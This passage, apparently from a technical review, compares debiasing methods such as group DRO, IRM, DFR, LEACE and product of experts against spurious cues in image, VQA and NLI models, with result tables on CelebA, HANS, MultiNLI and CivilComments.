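| Learning not to learn | Trains the encoder against an adversary that predicts the cue | Yes | 79.2 | 28.6 |
| IRM | Penalises differences between environments | Yes | 79.8 | 39.3 |
| Learning from failure | Gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong | No | 77.8 | 45.1 |
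| Spectral decoupling | Penalises large scores so that one dominant feature does not stop the model from learning others | No | 88.6 | 46.9 |

Group DRO scored 8.2 points above the plain model on CelebA but 18.4 points below it on GQA-OOD. Spectral decoupling was the only method that clearly improved the CelebA score and also raised the GQA-OOD score by more than a point.

The GQA-OOD scores for methods with cue labels are averages that hide large differences. Gender is an obvious cue to label in CelebA, but VQA has no agreed list of cues. Shrestha and colleagues therefore tried four definitions of the groups, each in a separate run:

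| Method | Common or rare answer (2 groups) | Answer type, such as colours (115) | Answer (1,833) | Answer type and subject, such as colours of bags (133,328) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group upweighting | 43.3 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 24.2 |
| Group DRO | 46.9 | 10.8 | 28.6 | 19.4 |
| RUBi, modified | 44.1 | 5.6 | – | 22.6 |
| Learning not to learn | 42.9 | 32.4 | – | 10.7 |
| IRM | 47.2 | 40.4 | 35.8 | 33.8 |

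With only two groups, group DRO and IRM scored about two points above the plain model's 44.8%, roughly the same as spectral decoupling. This way of defining the groups favours the methods most, because the test measures accuracy on exactly those two groups. With any finer definition, every method did worse than the plain model.

Each of these scores comes from a single run, and the researchers chose the settings by training on 10% of the data. The gains of about two points could therefore be due to chance, but the losses of 20 or 30 points are too large to be explained that way.

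One likely cause of the losses is that group DRO and upweighting give small groups a lot of influence, and many of the 133,328 groups probably contain only a few questions. The problem with RUBi and learning not to learn is that they discourage the main model from using the group label, but the model needs to distinguish questions that ask for a colour from those that ask for an object. Learning not to learn did worst when the label also included the subject of the question, which fits this explanation.

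The change from images to questions may not be the main problem, because several methods also failed on images with many cues. Shrestha and colleagues' Biased MNIST, which shares its name with a coloured-digit dataset by Bahng and colleagues, places each digit in a 3 × 3 grid and links seven properties to the digit, including its colour, its position and the shapes around it. Each property takes the value usually paired with that digit in 70% of the training images.

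On test images without these links, ordinary training scored 42.0%. In runs that each labelled one of the seven cues, group DRO averaged 27.2%, group upweighting 30.1% and the modified RUBi 38.9%. These three methods relied less on the labelled cue but still relied heavily on the others. When more cues were labelled at once, none of the methods that use cue labels matched ordinary training, and several got worse. Learning from failure, which uses no cue labels, scored highest at 56.6%.

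On CelebA, the methods that improved accuracy on blond people reduced it on everyone else. Accuracy on blond men also depended heavily on the data used to choose settings, especially for group DRO, group upweighting and RUBi. All the scores above come from settings chosen on a validation set that weights the groups equally, which requires knowing the groups.

### Group methods and erasure on text

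Group DRO was developed for text as well as images. Researchers often divide MultiNLI by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation, and Ravuru and Srivastava trace this division to the paper that introduced group DRO. IRM, by contrast, was first tested on images of coloured digits.

Two other methods work with the errors or the final layer of an ordinary model:

- *Just Train Twice* (JTT) trains a model normally, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with more weight on them. It assumes that these errors are mostly examples where the cue misleads.
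- *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) trains a model normally and freezes the representation *h*. It then retrains only the final step, *Wh* + *b*, on data where every combination of cue and label is equally common. It assumes that *h* already contains the signal. Its original paper included a test on toxic comments.

Ravuru and Srivastava compared both with product of experts, LEACE and a newer method called SCER, which regularises directions in the representation and adds a loss for the worst group. They did not include group DRO or IRM. For most methods, the cue labels came from the rules that UNMASK had found and verified, so nobody had to label examples by hand.

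They also used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The cue is the mention of an identity, such as a religion, which is more common in toxic comments. The table shows averages over three runs. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among six groups in MultiNLI and among 16 in CivilComments.

| Training | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | MultiNLI worst group, BERT | CivilComments worst group, BERT |
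|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4 | 74.5 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 78.0 | 71.3 | 66.0 |
| Product of experts with group reweighting | 65.0 | 78.6 | 73.2 | 64.7 |
| SCER | 59.6 | 75.3 | 73.9 | 67.1 |
| DFR | – | – | 37.9 | 71.8 |
| DFR, whole model retrained | 56.8 | 76.7 | 68.6 | 67.0 |
| JTT | 58.2 | 72.5 | 62.5 | – |
| LEACE | 57.3 | 71.6 | 35.2 | 65.4 |

**Product of experts** with group reweighting had the largest gain on HANS, adding 12.6 points for BERT while lowering MultiNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points. But BERT still classified only about 37% of the non-entailed pairs correctly, up from 5%. The gain also varied a lot between runs. With ordinary product of experts, accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs was 37% in one run and 75% in another.

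DFR did best on CivilComments, where it slightly exceeded the 70.1% that its original paper reports with hand-labelled groups. On MultiNLI, it lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points and its worst-group accuracy by 24 points, without a compensating gain on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that BERT's representation already separates toxic from harmless comments, so retraining the final layer is enough. In NLI, the cues are spread over three labels, and retraining the final layer can't undo their effect. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed with DFR, so the quality of the representation probably matters too.

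In tests of the debiased BERT models with UNMASK's edits, DFR reduced the effect of removing a cue by 62% on average, compared with 52% for product of experts. A model can therefore react less to the cues without getting better at inference.

LEACE lowered BERT's score on MultiNLI by about 15 points, as one would expect when a method erases necessary cues such as overlap and negation. On CivilComments, where a mention of religion does not by itself make a comment toxic, LEACE raised worst-group accuracy by more than six points.

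The same problem is clearer in a test on film reviews, where words such as "superb" and "terrible" help indicate whether a review is positive or negative. In a single run, LEACE erased eight features based on such words from a BERT model trained on IMDB reviews, and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%.

JTT raised BERT's score on HANS by 5.8 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.0. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that RoBERTa's errors reflect harder problems that giving those examples extra weight doesn't fix. They left JTT out of the CivilComments comparison because BERT made errors on only about 3% of the examples, too few for the second round of training to work.

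### Language methods on images and video

Methods developed for language can also fail on images. Bahng and colleagues compared ReBias with RUBi and with learned-mixin with its entropy penalty, on all three of their image and video tasks:

| Test | Ordinary | Learned-mixin | RUBi | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, colours as in training | 100.0 | 15.2 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Coloured digits, random colours | 51.2 | 57.2 | 60.2 | 62.7 |
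| Nine ImageNet classes, texture-balanced | 88.8 | 62.7 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9 | 15.0 | 27.7 | 29.6 |
| Kinetics | 54.5 | 12.3 | 22.4 | 55.8 |
| Mimetics | 18.9 | 11.4 | 13.4 | 22.4 |

On Mimetics, the videos of mime artists, both language methods did worse than ordinary training. They also failed on Kinetics, the ordinary test, where guessing among the ten classes would score 10%, so their Mimetics scores come from models that never learned to recognise the actions. Bahng and colleagues suggest that changing the model's scores during training stops it from converging on a task this difficult. ReBias only adds a penalty and doesn't change the scores.

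The comparison may also have disadvantaged the language methods. Bahng and colleagues carried over only the methods' training objectives, although the original versions also alter the biased model's training data. They used the same batch size, learning rate and number of passes through the data for every method, which may not have suited all of them.

Learned-mixin failed differently on the digits, by learning to avoid the digit that the colour suggested. When 99.9% of the training images had the usual colour for their digit, it scored 2.9% on test images that also had the usual colour, well below the 10% expected from guessing. An overconfident biased model can cause this reversal, as it can with product of experts.

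RUBi did much better on the digits. It beat ReBias by 90.4% to 76.0% when 99.5% of the training images had the usual colour, and by 93.6% to 88.1% when 99.0% did. ReBias had the higher average only because it did better with the two strongest colour cues. Since most known language cues are weaker than any of the colour cues tested, the average is a poor guide to which method would work better on language.

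RUBi can work on photographs. In Shrestha and colleagues' comparison, it raised accuracy on CelebA from 80.3% to 87.2%, although its extra branch received gender labels instead of a partial input.

### The gain from a stronger pretrained model

Switching to a different pretrained model often improves accuracy on HANS more than debiasing does. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI without any debiasing. The table gives HANS accuracy with the standard library and with their own training code, which also trained for longer in some cases. The MultiNLI scores are from the runs with the standard library.

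| Model | Parameters, in millions | MultiNLI | HANS, library | HANS, own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-medium | 42 | 79.6 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 83.1 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.3 | 80.0 | 82.1 |

RoBERTa-large reached 80 to 82% on HANS and also had the highest MultiNLI accuracy in the table, whereas debiasing usually lowers MultiNLI accuracy.

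Parameter count explains only part of this. RoBERTa-base is only slightly larger than BERT-base but scored 9 to 19 points higher on HANS. ALBERT-base, which uses the same weights in several layers, did at least as well as BERT-base with a tenth of the parameters. All the BERT versions up to BERT-medium scored between 50% and about 52%, so making a very small BERT larger did not help.

In the UNMASK experiments, replacing BERT with RoBERTa raised HANS accuracy by 22.1 points, from 52.4% to 74.5%, more than the 12.6 points that the best debiasing method added to BERT. Applying the same method to RoBERTa added another 4.1 points.

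A model can score well overall and still rely on shortcuts. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, RoBERTa without debiasing correctly classified 80.5% of the non-entailed pairs that test lexical overlap, but only 30.2% of those that test subsequences and 40.7% of those that test constituents. Most of its advantage over BERT therefore comes from the lexical overlap pairs.

Bhargava and colleagues also found that RoBERTa still favours entailment when it is unsure. They took training examples on which the model had low confidence and inserted random characters into 30% of the content words. This reduced the word overlap, so a model that relied only on overlap should have predicted entailment less often. Instead, RoBERTa-base became 11.9 points more accurate on entailment and 8.4 points less accurate on contradiction. BERT-base gained 18.2 points on entailment and lost 28.9 on contradiction.

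Better pretraining did not help with every cue. On CivilComments, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy with ordinary training was 55.7%, compared with 59.0% for BERT. DFR raised both to about 72%.
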